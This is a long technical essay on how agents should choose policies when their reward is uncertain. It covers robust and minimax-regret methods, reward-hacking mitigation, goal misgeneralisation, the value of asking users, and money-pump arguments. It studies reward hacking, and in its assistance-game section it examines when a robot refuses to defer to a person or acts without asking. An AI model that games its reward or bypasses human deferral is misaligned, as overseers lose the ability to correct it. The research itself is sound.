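The last column shows the results of using the penalty alone, which means picking the most typical answer regardless of its score. This beat the reward model on every test and beat the combination on two. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from keeping to the language model's usual behaviour, which is caution in the sense of following a default. With a better reward model, the scores would presumably have added more.

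More pessimism wasn't always better. In a separate run on GSM8K, accuracy with 512 answers rose from 71.2 per cent without the penalty to 81.0 per cent with a penalty weight of 0.8, then fell to 79.8 per cent when the penalty was used alone. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes the same risk in training, where too much pessimism excludes good policies by underrating them.

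### When guarding against bad rewards means keeping to a default

The usual penalty for moving away from earlier behaviour is itself a worst-case rule in disguise. Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, draw on earlier work that established this connection. For a model that gives one answer to a prompt, the penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution of answers is from the reference policy's. Maximising the score r minus this penalty is the same as maximising worst-case value over all rewards r̃ for which

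E[exp((r − r̃)/β)] ≤ 1,

where the expectation runs over the reference policy's answers. Under this condition, r can overrate an answer that the reference policy gives with probability p by at most β log(1/p). For an answer that it gives half the time, the limit is 0.69β. For one that it gives once in a thousand times, the limit is 6.9β. The set allows larger errors on rarer answers, so guarding against the worst reward in it keeps the agent close to its default.

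Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, use a different set of rewards. They assume that the designer's reward, the proxy, has a known correlation ρ with the true reward on the states and actions that a reference policy visits. Their set contains every reward that has this correlation with the proxy and a fixed mean and spread under the reference policy. Fixing the mean and spread gives the candidate rewards a common zero point and scale.

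Suppose there are four actions, the reference policy picks each equally often, the proxy gives 1 to two of them and −1 to the others, and ρ is 0.8. The candidate rewards have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the reference policy is worth 0 under all of them. A policy that always takes one of the two favoured actions may be worth as little as 0.8 − 0.6 × √2, or about −0.05, because the true reward for that particular action may be low. Splitting choices equally between the two favoured actions guarantees 0.8, because any candidate reward that gives one of them less than 0.8 gives the other more by the same amount. The worst-case agent therefore spreads its choices over all the actions the proxy favours.

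The correlation does not constrain rewards for actions that the reference policy never takes, so the worst reward for those actions can be arbitrarily bad. An agent following the worst-case value rule must therefore take only actions that the reference policy sometimes takes. If the delivery robot's reference policy had only ever taken the detour, the rule would never allow the shortcut. This holds however strong the correlation is, unless the set separately limits rewards for unfamiliar actions.

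Liu, Sun and Zheng compared their method with an earlier one that trains on the proxy and penalises differences in occupancy from the reference policy. In five simulated environments, their method produced policies with higher worst-case returns. Because the method optimises worst-case return, the more persuasive result is that the policies' returns were also higher on average, and varied less, over a wide range of correlations.

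Liu, Summa and colleagues address a different weakness of large reward sets. Many candidate rewards differ only by potential shaping, so an algorithm that searches for the worst reward can waste time moving among them. Their method keeps one reward from each group of candidates that differ only in this way. It produced higher returns in fewer training steps than standard methods, and its policies lost less when the experimenters perturbed the rewards.

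This reduction also provably leaves every policy's worst-case value unchanged, so the improvement comes from an easier search. The proof requires shaping that adds nothing to a policy's total value, because otherwise the choice of representative could change the result. For example, suppose two actions earn r₁ and r₂, each anywhere from 0 to 1, so both guarantee 0. If we subtract r₂ from both rewards, the first action guarantees −1 and the second still guarantees 0, so the worst-case value rule now always selects the second action.

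### Minimax regret over environments

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses a set of environments instead of a set of rewards. The trainer knows the right reward but not which environments the agent will meet later. The danger is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in new environments but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. In one test, a mouse searches mazes for cheese that is almost always in the top left corner, so it may learn to run to the corner and ignore the cheese.

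Standard training maximises average return, which this mistake may barely reduce. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and the cheese is outside the corner in only 1 per cent of mazes, always running to the corner lowers the average by at most 0.01. Training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum may therefore produce a mouse that ignores the cheese. Minimax regret training adds an adversary that looks for mazes where the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible return. If the mouse always runs to the corner, the adversary can choose mazes with the cheese elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within 0.01 of the minimax-regret optimum falls short of the best possible return by at most 0.01 in every maze.

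The experiments tested this in three grid worlds. The share of training mazes that distinguish the two goals ranged from 0.001 per cent to 10 per cent. Standard training needed a share of about 10 per cent to succeed in two of the worlds and about 1 per cent in the third. In the world with cheese in the corner, every regret-based method succeeded at 1 per cent. The strongest method, which could edit mazes and calculate the best possible return exactly, was robust in all three worlds at every share above zero.

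In practice, a trainer often can't calculate the best possible return. A version that was easier to compute estimated it as the highest return the mouse had achieved so far in each maze. This failed in the most complex world, where the mouse had to collect keys and open chests. High returns were rare there in the mazes that mattered, so the estimate understated how far the mouse fell short of the best possible return. As a result, one regret-based method did worse than standard training.

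Abdel Sadek and colleagues also trained for worst-case value, using an adversary that chose the mazes where the mouse earned least. The adversary soon favoured mazes in which walls cut the cheese off completely. These made up about 80 per cent of its collection in most runs, compared with about 18 per cent of the ordinary training mazes. The mouse did badly even in ordinary mazes, because it trained mostly in mazes where every policy earns nothing. A regret-based adversary has no reason to choose an unsolvable maze, since every policy has zero regret there.

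The success of minimax regret in these mazes doesn't carry over directly to unknown rewards. The mouse can see where the cheese is, so a single policy can be optimal in every maze, and the smallest possible maximum regret is zero. The delivery robot can't see x, and every policy has a maximum regret of at least 24/11. The mouse's training also relied on a correct reward signal in the rare mazes where the two goals differ, which an agent with only a set of candidate rewards lacks.

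## What an agent does when several policies are permitted

The delivery robot's detour is worth 8 and its shortcut is worth 10 + x, where x lies between −10 and 1. Maximality, E-admissibility and interval dominance all permit both routes, but the robot can take only one. It could pick a route arbitrarily, toss a coin, keep to the route it already uses, apply a second rule, or ask someone about x.

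### Why permitted policies aren't equally good

If someone thinks two options are exactly equally good, a small improvement to either one, such as an extra £1, is enough to make them prefer that option. Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025), in *Choosing How to Choose*, treat this as a mark of indifference.

Two policies are equally good only if they have the same value under every reward in the set. The robot's two routes don't, and a small improvement to one doesn't settle the choice between them. If the detour's value rises from 8 to 8.1, the shortcut is still better whenever x is above −1.9, so all three rules still permit both routes. The shortcut can beat the detour by as much as 3, so the detour would need a bonus of more than 3 to be better under every reward. The detour can beat the shortcut by as much as 8, so the shortcut would need a bonus of more than 8. With only these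 two routes available, the bonus must exceed the route's maximum regret.

Bradley, in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, compares applying such rules to a vegetarian crossing every meat dish off a menu. The vegetarian may still like some of the remaining dishes much more than others. Bradley concludes that maximality is a necessary condition for a reasonable choice, but that nobody has found a convincing sufficient condition, because every stricter rule in the comparison violates some plausible principle.

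The difference affects whether the robot should find out more about x. If the two routes were equally good under every reward, it would gain nothing by doing so. Here, one route may be much better than the other, so the information could be valuable.

### Picking arbitrarily

The simplest approach is to take any permitted policy. This requires no further analysis, and the agent never gets stuck waiting for a reason to prefer one policy when that reason may not exist. Levi points out that an agent can choose an E-admissible option, meaning one that is best under at least one candidate reward function the evidence hasn't ruled out, without being committed to the view that it is the best option.

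The drawback is that permitted policies can carry very different risks. Among the six policies, E-admissibility permits both 1 and 3, although policy 1 may be worth 1.16 less than policy 3 and at most 0.10 more. "Arbitrary" choices also tend to follow some hidden pattern. If a program always takes the first permitted policy on its list, whoever sets the list's order controls the choice. An agent that picks afresh each time can also end up worse off over a series of choices, as Pettigrew (2025) illustrates in *Choosing from a point of view* with two bets on a tennis match.

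Arbitrary picks can even combine badly within a single plan. Suppose a chance event leads with equal probability to one of two states, each offering the six policies. Picking policy 1 in one state and policy 2 in the other is worth only 2 at every weight, while following policy 3 in both is worth 2 + w, which is at least 2.28.

The agent can avoid this by picking one reward function from the set, instead of a policy, and following the best policy for it in every state, so the whole plan is optimal for that reward. But it then behaves exactly as if it knew which reward was right, and using a set was supposed to make that pretence unnecessary. The remaining difference is that it can still tell its user that the evidence doesn't favour the chosen reward over the others, and that another choice would have been just as defensible.

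### Randomising

Choosing at random stops anyone from steering the choice through the order of a list and gives every permitted policy a chance, but it can be a poor compromise between the candidate rewards. A fair coin toss between policies 1 and 2 is worth only 2 at every weight, for the same reason as the plan that combined them. Choosing with equal probability among the four policies that maximality permits is worth at most 2.26, which is less than policy 3 is worth at any weight. Bradley notes that with sets of probabilities, too, a mixture of undominated options can itself be dominated.

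Minimax regret and the worst-case value rule each select a mixture of policies 2 and 3. These mixtures do better because both policies are best at w = 0.4. An agent that wants to randomise should therefore first find policies that are best for the same reward, then use another rule to set the probabilities.

### Using a rule to judge itself

Pettigrew and colleagues examine these ways of finishing a choice by applying each rule to itself. An agent that doesn't yet know which menu of options it will face uses the rule to compare picking strategies, each of which names one option for every possible menu. A rule is self-undermining if it forbids every picking strategy that complies with it. Pettigrew and colleagues argue that no such rule can be correct, since it can't be irrational to follow the correct theory of rational choice.

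The worst-case value rule fails this test. Their example translates Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 experiment with an urn of coloured balls directly into rewards. The first of three base rewards has weight 1/3, and the other two share the remaining 2/3 in an unknown proportion. The agent will face one of two menus, each with probability 1/2.

| Option | Value under r₁ | Value under r₂ | Value under r₃ | Worst-case value |
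|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menu 1: A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Menu 1: B | 1 | 11 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Menu 2: C | 11 | 1 | 11 | 4.33 |
| Menu 2: D | 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.67 |

The worst-case value rule picks A from the first menu and D from the second. Under every base reward, these choices are worth 5 on average, while picking B and C is worth 6. An agent that uses the rule to compare strategies will therefore reject the strategy of following the rule.

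Minimax regret selects B and C, so it passes in this case, but it can fail in others. Suppose the robot starts from a north depot with probability 3/4 and from a south depot with probability 1/4, and both depots offer the same detour and shortcut. If a robot that can't randomise applies minimax regret at either depot, it takes the detour, which has a maximum regret of 3. But a plan made before the starting depot is known can take the detour from the north and the shortcut from the south, so that the random start determines the route. This plan has an expected regret of 3 × 3/4 = 2.25 if x is 1, and 8 × 1/4 = 2 if x is −10. Its maximum regret is therefore 2.25, so minimax regret prefers it to taking the detour from both depots.

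E-admissibility and maximality do better. An agent can comply with both by picking one reward from the set and maximising it on every menu, and both rules permit that strategy. But they reject many other compliant strategies. If the probabilities of the menus are independent of the reward, E-admissibility permits only strategies that are optimal for a single reward on all the menus that might come up. The same holds for maximality if the agent also has precise probabilities for the menus and exact ties have probability zero. Under these conditions both rules forbid uncoordinated picking and usually forbid randomising among all the permitted options.

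Pettigrew's earlier solo draft, *On choosing how to choose* (2023), concluded that nearly all the rules for sets of probabilities undermine themselves. The joint paper draws that conclusion only about rules that reject every compliant strategy, and it leaves open how much E-admissibility then differs from letting people choose their own probabilities.

A defender of the worst-case value rule could reply that the rule is meant for ordinary choices, not for choosing strategies. Pettigrew and colleagues answer that its supporters present it as a general theory. Their answer is especially strong for an agent in a known decision process, because the menus are states, the transition rule gives their probabilities, and a picking strategy is a policy, which a designer has to choose in advance.

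A more serious objection is that only one of the menus will actually come up, so it is unclear why the agent's choice on one should depend on what it would have done on another. Pettigrew and colleagues acknowledge this doubt about the value of coordination. The objection is weaker when the reward is fixed but unknown, because a designer evaluating the whole plan will see that uncoordinated choices can make it worse whatever the reward is.

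### Keeping to the status quo

An agent that already follows a policy can keep it until it finds one that is better under every reward in the set. In the 1980s the economist Truman Bewley proposed a similar rule, which he called inertia, for people whose beliefs are a set of probabilities. Any change the agent makes is then an improvement whichever reward is correct, and users can predict what the agent will do. The agent needs little computation to apply the rule, because it only has to test its current policy. The linear program for maximality does this and returns a better policy if there is one.

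However, the agent's final policy depends on the policy it starts with. If it starts with policy 6, it switches to policy 1, the only one of the six that dominates policy 6. If it starts with policy 4, it switches to policy 5. In either case it keeps the new policy, even though policy 1 can do much worse than policy 3.

The status quo can also be unclear. If the robot starts switched off, it will turn on and take the detour, the only route better than staying off under every reward. If its predecessor always took the shortcut and that counts as the status quo, the robot will take the shortcut too. If people have tried and accepted a status quo, that is some evidence of what they want and a good reason to favour it, but an initial setting that nobody thought about provides no such evidence.

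### Applying a second rule

Levi allows, but does not require, an agent to choose among the E-admissible options by a second criterion, such as the highest worst-case value. Using such a criterion expresses the agent's further concern for security. Levi doesn't regard it as pessimism about which candidate is correct, because the E-admissibility test has already used everything the agent believes.

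Of the six policies, the first step leaves 1, 2 and 3, and the second selects policy 3, which has the highest guarantee of the three. Minimax regret would also select policy 3. Without the first step, the worst-case value rule would have selected policy 5. Walley instead applies maximality first and treats worst-case value as one of several rules an agent might use second. Maximality then doesn't change what the worst-case value rule selects, because that rule never selects a dominated policy.

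The main objection to Levi's two steps is that adding an option the agent doesn't choose can change its choice. Bradley gives an example from Teddy Seidenfeld. In it, any weighting of two base rewards is possible, and the options have the following values.

| Option | Value under r₁ | Value under r₂ |
|---|---|---|
| t | 10 | 0 |
| u | 3 | 3 |
| v | −1 | 8 |

If only t and u are available, both are E-admissible, and the agent chooses u because it guarantees 3. When v is added, no weight makes u best, so the agent must choose between t and v. It chooses t, which guarantees 0. Adding v therefore lowers the agent's guarantee from 3 to 0, even though the agent doesn't choose v and u is still available.

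Levi accepts this kind of reversal. In his view, the agent never judged u better than t overall, so it has no ranking to contradict. That explains why the reversal isn't inconsistent, but not why an agent that cares about security should give up a guarantee of 3. Bradley considers the reversal a serious fault and would rather use maximality alone, even though it often leaves the choice open.

The problem disappears if the agent can randomise. Choosing t with probability 9/19 and v otherwise has value 80/19, about 4.21, under both base rewards, so the agent does better than with u even in the worst case. When all mixtures are available and the reward set is convex, the option with the highest worst-case value is always E-admissible, so Levi's two steps give the same result as the worst-case rule alone.

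A second rule has its own weaknesses. Worst-case value still depends on each reward function's zero point, so adding 3 to every policy's value at w = 0.7 changes the second step's choice from policy 3 to policy 2.

### Paying to find out

The robot's remaining option is to ask. Suppose it can pay 1 to learn x before it sets out. It then takes whichever route is better, so asking is worth

max(8, 10 + x) − 1,

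which is 7 when x is −2 or less and 9 + x when x is higher.

| Option | x = −10 | x = −2 | x = 1 | Lowest value | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Shortcut | 0 | 8 | 11 | 0 | 8 |
| Ask | 7 | 7 | 10 | 7 | 1 |

Under minimax regret, the robot asks the question. It loses only the 1 unit of reward that asking takes away, so its regret is 1 for every x, and no mixture of the three options has a lower maximum regret.

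Under the worst-case value rule, the robot doesn't ask, because asking guarantees only 7 and the detour guarantees 8. In the worst case, the answer only confirms that the robot should take the detour, which it would have taken anyway. The robot would therefore refuse to ask even if the penalty for asking were very small.

Under the worst-case value rule, the agent also refuses to give up reward to ask about the reward function whenever the reward set is convex and it can randomise. The highest value it can guarantee without asking equals the lowest optimal value over the set, and knowing the reward function in advance couldn't guarantee more. If the set isn't convex, the agent may give up reward to ask. In Grand-Clément's example, each of two candidate reward functions gives 1 to a different action. Randomising guarantees 1/2 and asking guarantees 1 minus the reward given up, so the agent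 asks if it would give up less than 1/2.

Maximality permits the robot to ask because neither route, nor any mixture of the two, beats that option for every x. Asking is better than the detour when x is above −1 and better than the shortcut when x is below −3.

Whether E-admissibility permits asking depends on what counts as a candidate. If the candidates are single values of x, it forbids asking, because for any given x the best route is worth max(8, 10 + x) and asking is worth 1 less. It permits asking if the candidates are probability distributions over x. For example, at even odds on x = −10 and x = 1, asking is worth (7 + 10)/2 = 8.5 on average, while the detour is worth 8 and the shortcut 5.5. If x can only be −10 or 1, asking is best whenever the probability of 1 is between 1/3 and 7/8.

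Over single values of x, maximality and E-admissibility therefore disagree about asking, even though the set is convex and the robot can randomise. This is because the value of asking isn't linear in the reward. Asking is worth 7 when x is −4.5, the average of −10 and 1, but its average value over −10 and 1 is 8.5. The shortcut is worth 5.5 in both cases.

Using distributions as the candidates restores the agreement, because the average value of any plan, including one that asks questions, is linear in the probabilities. For plans that don't ask questions, the change makes no difference, since only the mean reward matters and a convex set already contains it. An agent that uses E-admissibility should therefore use distributions whenever it can ask questions. It doesn't have to adopt any one of them as its belief, so it still doesn't need a prior. But a distribution over x makes sense only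 if x is a fact that someone could find out.

Suppose that getting a complete answer reduces the robot's return by c. Asking then has a regret of c under every reward, so another plan can dominate it only if that plan's regret is below c under every reward. Maximality therefore rules out asking exactly when c is greater than the minimax regret of the options without asking, which is 24/11 (about 2.18) if the robot can randomise and 3 if it can't. An agent that minimises its maximum regret stops asking at the same threshold. An agent with a prior would never give up more than 24/11 for the answer, and at even odds on the two extreme values it would give up at most 1.5.

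### Which questions to ask

Few users could state a whole reward function in answer to one question. In the experiments by Regan and Boutilier, each question asked whether the reward for one state-action pair was at least halfway between its current limits. The robot's first question would be whether x is at least −4.5. If the answer is no, the detour is best for every remaining x. If it is yes, the shortcut's maximum regret falls to 2.5, and a robot that can't randomise would now take it. Halving the limits is simple, but it ignores where the best route changes. The shortcut is better when x is above −2 and the detour is better when x is below it, so asking whether x is at least −2 would have settled the choice at once.

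In a large problem, the choice of which state-action pair to ask about matters more. Regan and Boutilier compared two methods for choosing. The first picks the pair with the widest gap between the limits on its reward. The second multiplies each pair's gap by its occupancy, under either the current policy or the rival policy that causes the current policy the most regret, and picks the pair with the largest product. Asking about a pair that neither policy visits won't reduce the maximum regret.

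The second method needed fewer than 100 questions on average to find a provably optimal policy in the random problems, and it left the limits on the reward function at 67.8 per cent of their original total width. The widest-gap method cut the total width to 15.6 per cent but reduced regret more slowly. An agent can therefore be sure its policy is optimal while knowing little about most of the reward function.

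In the larger problem with two servers, the regret-based questions covered about 106 of the 900 state-action pairs, or 12 per cent. When Regan and Boutilier chose questions the same way but with policies from the worst-case value rule, the questions covered 68 per cent of the pairs. This broader coverage helps to explain why those questions were less informative.

The agent can also use minimax regret to decide when to stop asking questions. A plan that begins with a question has a regret of at least the penalty for asking it, whatever the reward is. Once the agent has a policy whose maximum regret is below that penalty, following the policy is better than asking another question, whatever the reward is. If there is no penalty for asking, the agent can stop when its maximum regret is small enough for the user to accept. In the random problems, the later questions mostly served to prove that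 the policy was already close to optimal.

The simulated users always answered, and always correctly. Regan and Boutilier suggest that a program could treat "I'm not sure" as meaning that the reward is close to the figure in the question. This is reasonable when the user finds the reward and the figure nearly equal, but when the user can't compare them at all, it replaces a wide range of possible rewards with a narrow one.

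### When people can't rank the options

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) study what happens when the person the agent asks has several utility functions at once. They use an assistance game, a model in which a robot tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing what it is. The person first reports some preferences. The robot then considers replacing a status quo with a new action. It can take the action immediately, do nothing, or defer to the person, who either allows the action or switches the robot off and keeps the status quo.

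When the person has a single utility function and never makes mistakes, deferring always gives the better of the two actions, so a robot that is uncertain about the utility should always defer. A robot that is certain of the utility should never defer to a person who sometimes makes mistakes, because it would choose better by itself. Benavoli and colleagues also consider a penalty for deferring, under which a robot that is certain of the utility never defers, even to a person who makes no mistakes. This matches the result for E-admissibility over single rewards, where asking is never best once x is fixed.

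In 1,000 simulations, a robot learned from 30 noisy preferences before deciding what to do. It sometimes deferred when it used any of three methods for tracking its uncertainty, but never when it relied on a single best estimate of the utility.

With several utility functions, the person allows the new action only if it is better than the status quo, much as Bewley proposed. Proposition 5 in Benavoli and colleagues' paper shows that if the person makes no mistakes, neither acting immediately nor doing nothing ever dominates deferring, whether or not the robot is uncertain. If the person does make mistakes, deferring is always dominated when the robot is certain, but the result depends on the details when the robot is uncertain. These results concern cases in which one action is strictly better than the other. Otherwise, the robot remains undecided.

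The proposition therefore permits deferring without requiring it. For example, suppose the status quo is worth 5 under both of a person's utility functions, and the new action is worth 9 under one and 4 under the other. If the robot defers, the person keeps the status quo. Neither this result nor that of acting immediately dominates the other, so a robot that uses maximality may act without asking.

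**Forcing an answer makes things worse.** Benavoli and colleagues consider a person with two utility functions who must choose between x and y even when they can't compare them. Each time, the person combines the two functions with a weight that varies slightly around an average t. Let d₁ and d₂ be x's lead over y under the two functions. The person then chooses x with a probability of approximately

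Φ( (t·d₁ + (1 − t)·d₂) / (τ·|d₁ − d₂|) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and τ measures how much the weight varies. Suppose t is 0.5, τ is 0.1, and x is better by 4 under one function and worse by 3 under the other. The person chooses x about 76 per cent of the time and y the rest. If x were better by 4 and by 3, they would practically always choose x.

A robot that assumes one utility function treats these reversals as mistakes. If it is also certain about that function, it will refuse to defer to a person who has made no mistakes. The exact formula depends on how people resolve such conflicts, although Benavoli and colleagues cite other models of choice that have the same effect. They conclude that the usual method of training language models on human preferences is fundamentally flawed because it makes annotators always pick a winner. That conclusion goes further than their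 result, which rules out deference only when the robot is certain. A robot that keeps track of its uncertainty may still defer to someone who seems inconsistent.

Forced answers can also make a reward set too narrow. If the agent treats "x is better than y" as a fact about a single weight w on the first function, the answer implies that 4w − 3(1 − w) is at least 0, so w is at least 3/7. If the person gives the opposite answer the next day, w must also be at most 3/7. The only weight left is 3/7, at which x and y are equally good. The agent then concludes that the person is indifferent between x and y, when in fact they could not compare them, and it becomes certain of an exchange rate that the person never accepted.

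As a remedy, Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people keep both options. In one simulation, a program learned from 100 such choices how each of a person's two utility functions ranks the options. Such choices can't show how much better one option is than another under either function, so minimax regret would still require a scale from another source.

If the person really is torn about x, asking lowers the robot's reward by 1 and gains it nothing, because the answer "I can't say" leaves it with the same two routes. The robot can still let the person decide, since someone who can't state a value for x can still choose a route or keep the one already in use. But if people always keep the status quo when they are torn, the robot may rarely get to change anything. For example, if each utility function independently favoured a new action half the time, two functions would both favour it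 in one case out of 4, and ten functions would all favour it in one case out of 1,024.

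## Repeated choices and exploitation

Suppose an agent's current policy, A, is worth 2 under base reward r₁ and 0 under base reward r₂, written (2, 0). The true reward may be any weighted average of the two. Someone offers to swap A for B, worth (0, 2). Neither policy is better under every reward, so maximality and E-admissibility both permit the swap. The agent is then offered C, worth (1.9, −0.1), in exchange for B, and both rules permit that too. If it accepts both swaps, it ends up with a policy worth 0.1 less than A under every reward in the set.

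This is a money pump, a series of trades that the agent's own rule allows and that leaves it worse off by its own standards. The agent may next swap C for (−0.1, 1.9), and then swap that for (1.8, −0.2). If the trades continue this way, after twenty rounds the agent has lost 2 under every reward.

### One choice of policy or many

If the agent had compared all three policies at the start, both rules would have rejected C, because A dominates it. Let w be the weight on r₁. The first swap is an improvement only if w is below 0.5, and the second only if w is above 0.525, so no single reward makes both swaps improvements.

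An agent that chooses a whole policy once avoids this trap under maximality, E-admissibility, minimax regret and the worst-case value rule, because none of these rules selects a dominated policy when every policy is available.

Interval dominance offers no such protection. In the six-policy example, it lets an agent swap policy 1 for policy 6, a sure loss in a single step. It even lets an agent pay to keep the policy it already has. Policy A's value ranges from 0 to 2, and a payment of 1 shifts that range to −1 to 1. Because the two ranges overlap, interval dominance permits the payment, and it would permit any payment up to 2.

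A policy, strictly defined, specifies what to do in every state, including states in which someone makes an offer. The risk of exploitation arises when an agent replans at each step or receives offers that its model didn't include. Choosing one policy for all time is rarely possible. A contributor to the forum thread *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* asks who could know what actions will become available in the far future.

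### Refusing a sure gain

An agent can also do badly by turning offers down. Suppose it starts with (0, 0) and receives two offers, (3, −2) and then (−2, 3), each of which it may add to what it has. Accepting both gives (1, 1), a gain of 1 under every reward function.

An agent using the worst-case value rule refuses each offer considered on its own, because each could leave it 2 worse off. An agent that leaves its status quo only for something better under every reward function also refuses both. Maximality and E-admissibility allow an agent to refuse both offers but don't require it to.

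The worst-case agent accepts both offers if it knows that the second is coming and counts what it already holds. It can then see that accepting the first would lead it to accept the second, which would raise its guarantee from −2 to 1. Foresight doesn't help the status-quo agent. Once it held (3, −2), it would refuse to move to (1, 1), which is 2 worse under r₁. It therefore expects that accepting the first offer would leave it at (3, −2), so it stays at (0, 0). It collects the gain only if it can accept both offers as a package.

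In return, trades alone can't leave either agent with something worse under every reward than what it had at the start. Each swap gives the status-quo agent something better under every reward, and each swap the worst-case agent makes raises its guaranteed value.

An agent that minimizes maximum regret accepts both offers, even without foresight. For each offer, refusing has a maximum regret of 3 and accepting has a maximum regret of 2.

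### Cycles under minimax regret

Minimax regret has a different weakness, which appears with three base rewards. Suppose that under these rewards option X is worth (0, 1, 2), Y is worth (1, 2, 0) and Z is worth (2, 0, 1), and that the agent compares two options at a time without randomising.

When the agent chooses between X and Z, keeping X has a maximum regret of 2 (under r₁) and taking Z has a maximum regret of 1, so it takes Z. By the same reasoning it prefers Y to Z and X to Y, so its preferences form a cycle. It will make each swap even for a fee of 0.4, because staying put then has a maximum regret of 1.6 and swapping has one of 1.4. After three swaps the agent is back at X with 1.2 less reward under every reward function.

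Randomising slows the loss, but with the same fee the agent still accepts each offer with probability 0.53, so the fees add up without limit.

Looking ahead doesn't help either. Suppose the agent holds X and knows it will be offered X minus a fee of 0.4, then Y, then Z. Accepting any offer ends the series, and declining all three leaves it with X and no fee.

1. If it reached the last offer, it would take Z over X.
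2. At the second offer, it is therefore choosing between Y and Z, and it would take Y.
3. At the first offer, it is choosing between X minus 0.4 and Y, and it takes X minus 0.4.

*A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* gives a money-pump argument against any cyclic preferences. Unlike older versions, it needs no assumption about how the agent would behave after making an irrational move, because the rational move, found by working backwards, always ends the series.

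The cycle arises because the agent compares options in pairs. If it compares whole plans instead, X, Y and Z each have a maximum regret of 2 and paying the fee has a maximum regret of 2.4, so the agent never pays.

### Gustafsson's argument that preferences must be complete

So far, maximality and E-admissibility have allowed agents to choose in ways that lead to a loss but have not required them to, since the agents could have declined C. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) tries to show that such agents can be required to make losing choices, and therefore that a rational agent must be able to rank every pair of options. The argument has five main premises.

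1. **Small losses don't close a gap.** If an agent can't rank A and B, it still can't rank them after one of them has become slightly worse. Policies A and B satisfy this, because taking 0.1 from either leaves them unranked.
2. **Sure losses are irrational.** An agent that ends up with A minus 0.1, when it could have kept A for free, has made an irrational sequence of choices.
3. **An irrational sequence contains an irrational choice,** unless the agent's beliefs or preferences were irrational to begin with.
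4. **Only the remaining options matter.** Once the agent has given up A, the fact that it once had A has no bearing on what it should do next.
5. **A choice doesn't become irrational because of what happens later.** Expectations about later choices may matter, but the later choices themselves don't.

In the swap from A to B to C, choosing C over B isn't irrational by premise 4, since neither dominates the other. The mistake must therefore be giving up A. By premise 5, this is a mistake even if the agent would then have kept B. So, as a precaution, the agent should never give up an option for a choice between a worse version of it and something the agent can't rank against the original.

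The precaution stops this pump but allows another. The agent holds A, worth (2, 0), and knows that four offers will follow. Accepting one ends the series.

| Offer | Value if the agent accepts | If it declines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.9, −0.1) | offer 2 |
| 2 | (1.8, −0.2) | offer 3 |
| 3 | (0, 2) | offer 4 |
| 4 | (−0.1, 1.9) | it keeps A |

The agent might accept or decline offer 4, so declining offer 3 could lead to (−0.1, 1.9), which is worse than (0, 2), and couldn't lead to anything better than (0, 2) under every reward. Under the precaution, the agent therefore accepts offer 3. At offer 2, it might then choose either (1.8, −0.2) or (0, 2). Declining offer 1 could therefore lead to (1.8, −0.2), which is worse than (1.9, −0.1), and couldn't lead to anything better than (1.9, −0.1) under every reward. So the agent accepts offer 1, giving up 0.1 for a policy it already had.

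An obvious objection is that the agent could decline all four offers. The precaution at offer 3 only protects it from later accepting offer 4, and an agent that can rely on itself to decline offer 4 doesn't need that protection. Gustafsson considers an agent that is certain how it will break ties. He answers that if only the remaining options matter, it would not be irrational for the agent to break the tie the other way when the time came. The argument therefore depends on premise 4.

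For an agent that someone builds, it matters less whether premise 4 is a truth about rationality. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, points out that philosophers use money pumps to say what agents ought to do, whereas people in AI safety use them to predict what advanced agents will do. Money pumps support that prediction only if their premises are true of the agent. Premise 4 is false of a program that records what it has declined and acts on that record.

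Immunity to money pumps is also a low standard. If an agent's reward set contains a reward function and its exact opposite, the agent is safe from sure losses, but maximality rules out no policies.

### Elga's two bets

The example in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) requires only two offers and no backward induction. The first bet loses $10 if a claim H is true and wins $15 otherwise. The second wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise. The agent knows in advance that both will be offered, learns nothing about H in between, and values every dollar equally. These bets are the offers (−2, 3) and (3, −2) multiplied by five.

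Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational agent accepts at least one bet, because refusing both is certain to leave it $5 worse off than accepting both. An agent with a single probability for H always does so, because it accepts the first bet if that probability is below 60 per cent and the second if it is above 40 per cent, and at least one of these is always true. But the rules of Levi, Walley and several others allow an agent whose probability for H ranges from 10 to 80 per cent to refuse both.

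Levi accepts that result and sees no obligation to use the same probability for two separate decisions. Elga also quotes Seidenfeld, who had heard that General George Marshall defined a coward as someone who would take neither side of such a bet. Seidenfeld didn't know whether that was cowardice, but was sure that cowards may be rational. Elga has no further argument against people who find refusing both bets acceptable, and asks them to imagine the case vividly.

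He then examines four ways to forbid the double refusal while keeping a range of probabilities.

- **Betting as if at the midpoint.** An agent with a range of 10 to 80 per cent would act on exactly 45 per cent. If the evidence doesn't justify an exact probability, Elga objects, it can hardly justify exact betting odds.
- **Narrowing the range after each choice.** An agent that refuses the first bet would drop every probability below 60 per cent, and would then accept the second. But this changes its opinion without evidence. Someone who could reasonably wear either a rain poncho or a suede jacket would become confident of rain by putting on the poncho.
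- **Making a plan.** An agent that refuses the first bet would at the same time plan to accept the second.
- **Judging sequences.** Each refusal would be rational by itself, but refusing both would not be.

Elga argues against the last two by comparing two situations in which Sally, who cares only about money, considers the second bet. In one she has already refused the first bet, and in the other nobody offered it to her. Her beliefs and the possible payoffs are the same in both, so he concludes that rationality requires the same of her in both. This is Gustafsson's premise 4 applied to bets.

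Elga's conclusion would require an agent with a reward set to act on one weighting of the rewards. The agent could choose which weighting, since Elga allows that the same evidence may permit many different exact probabilities.

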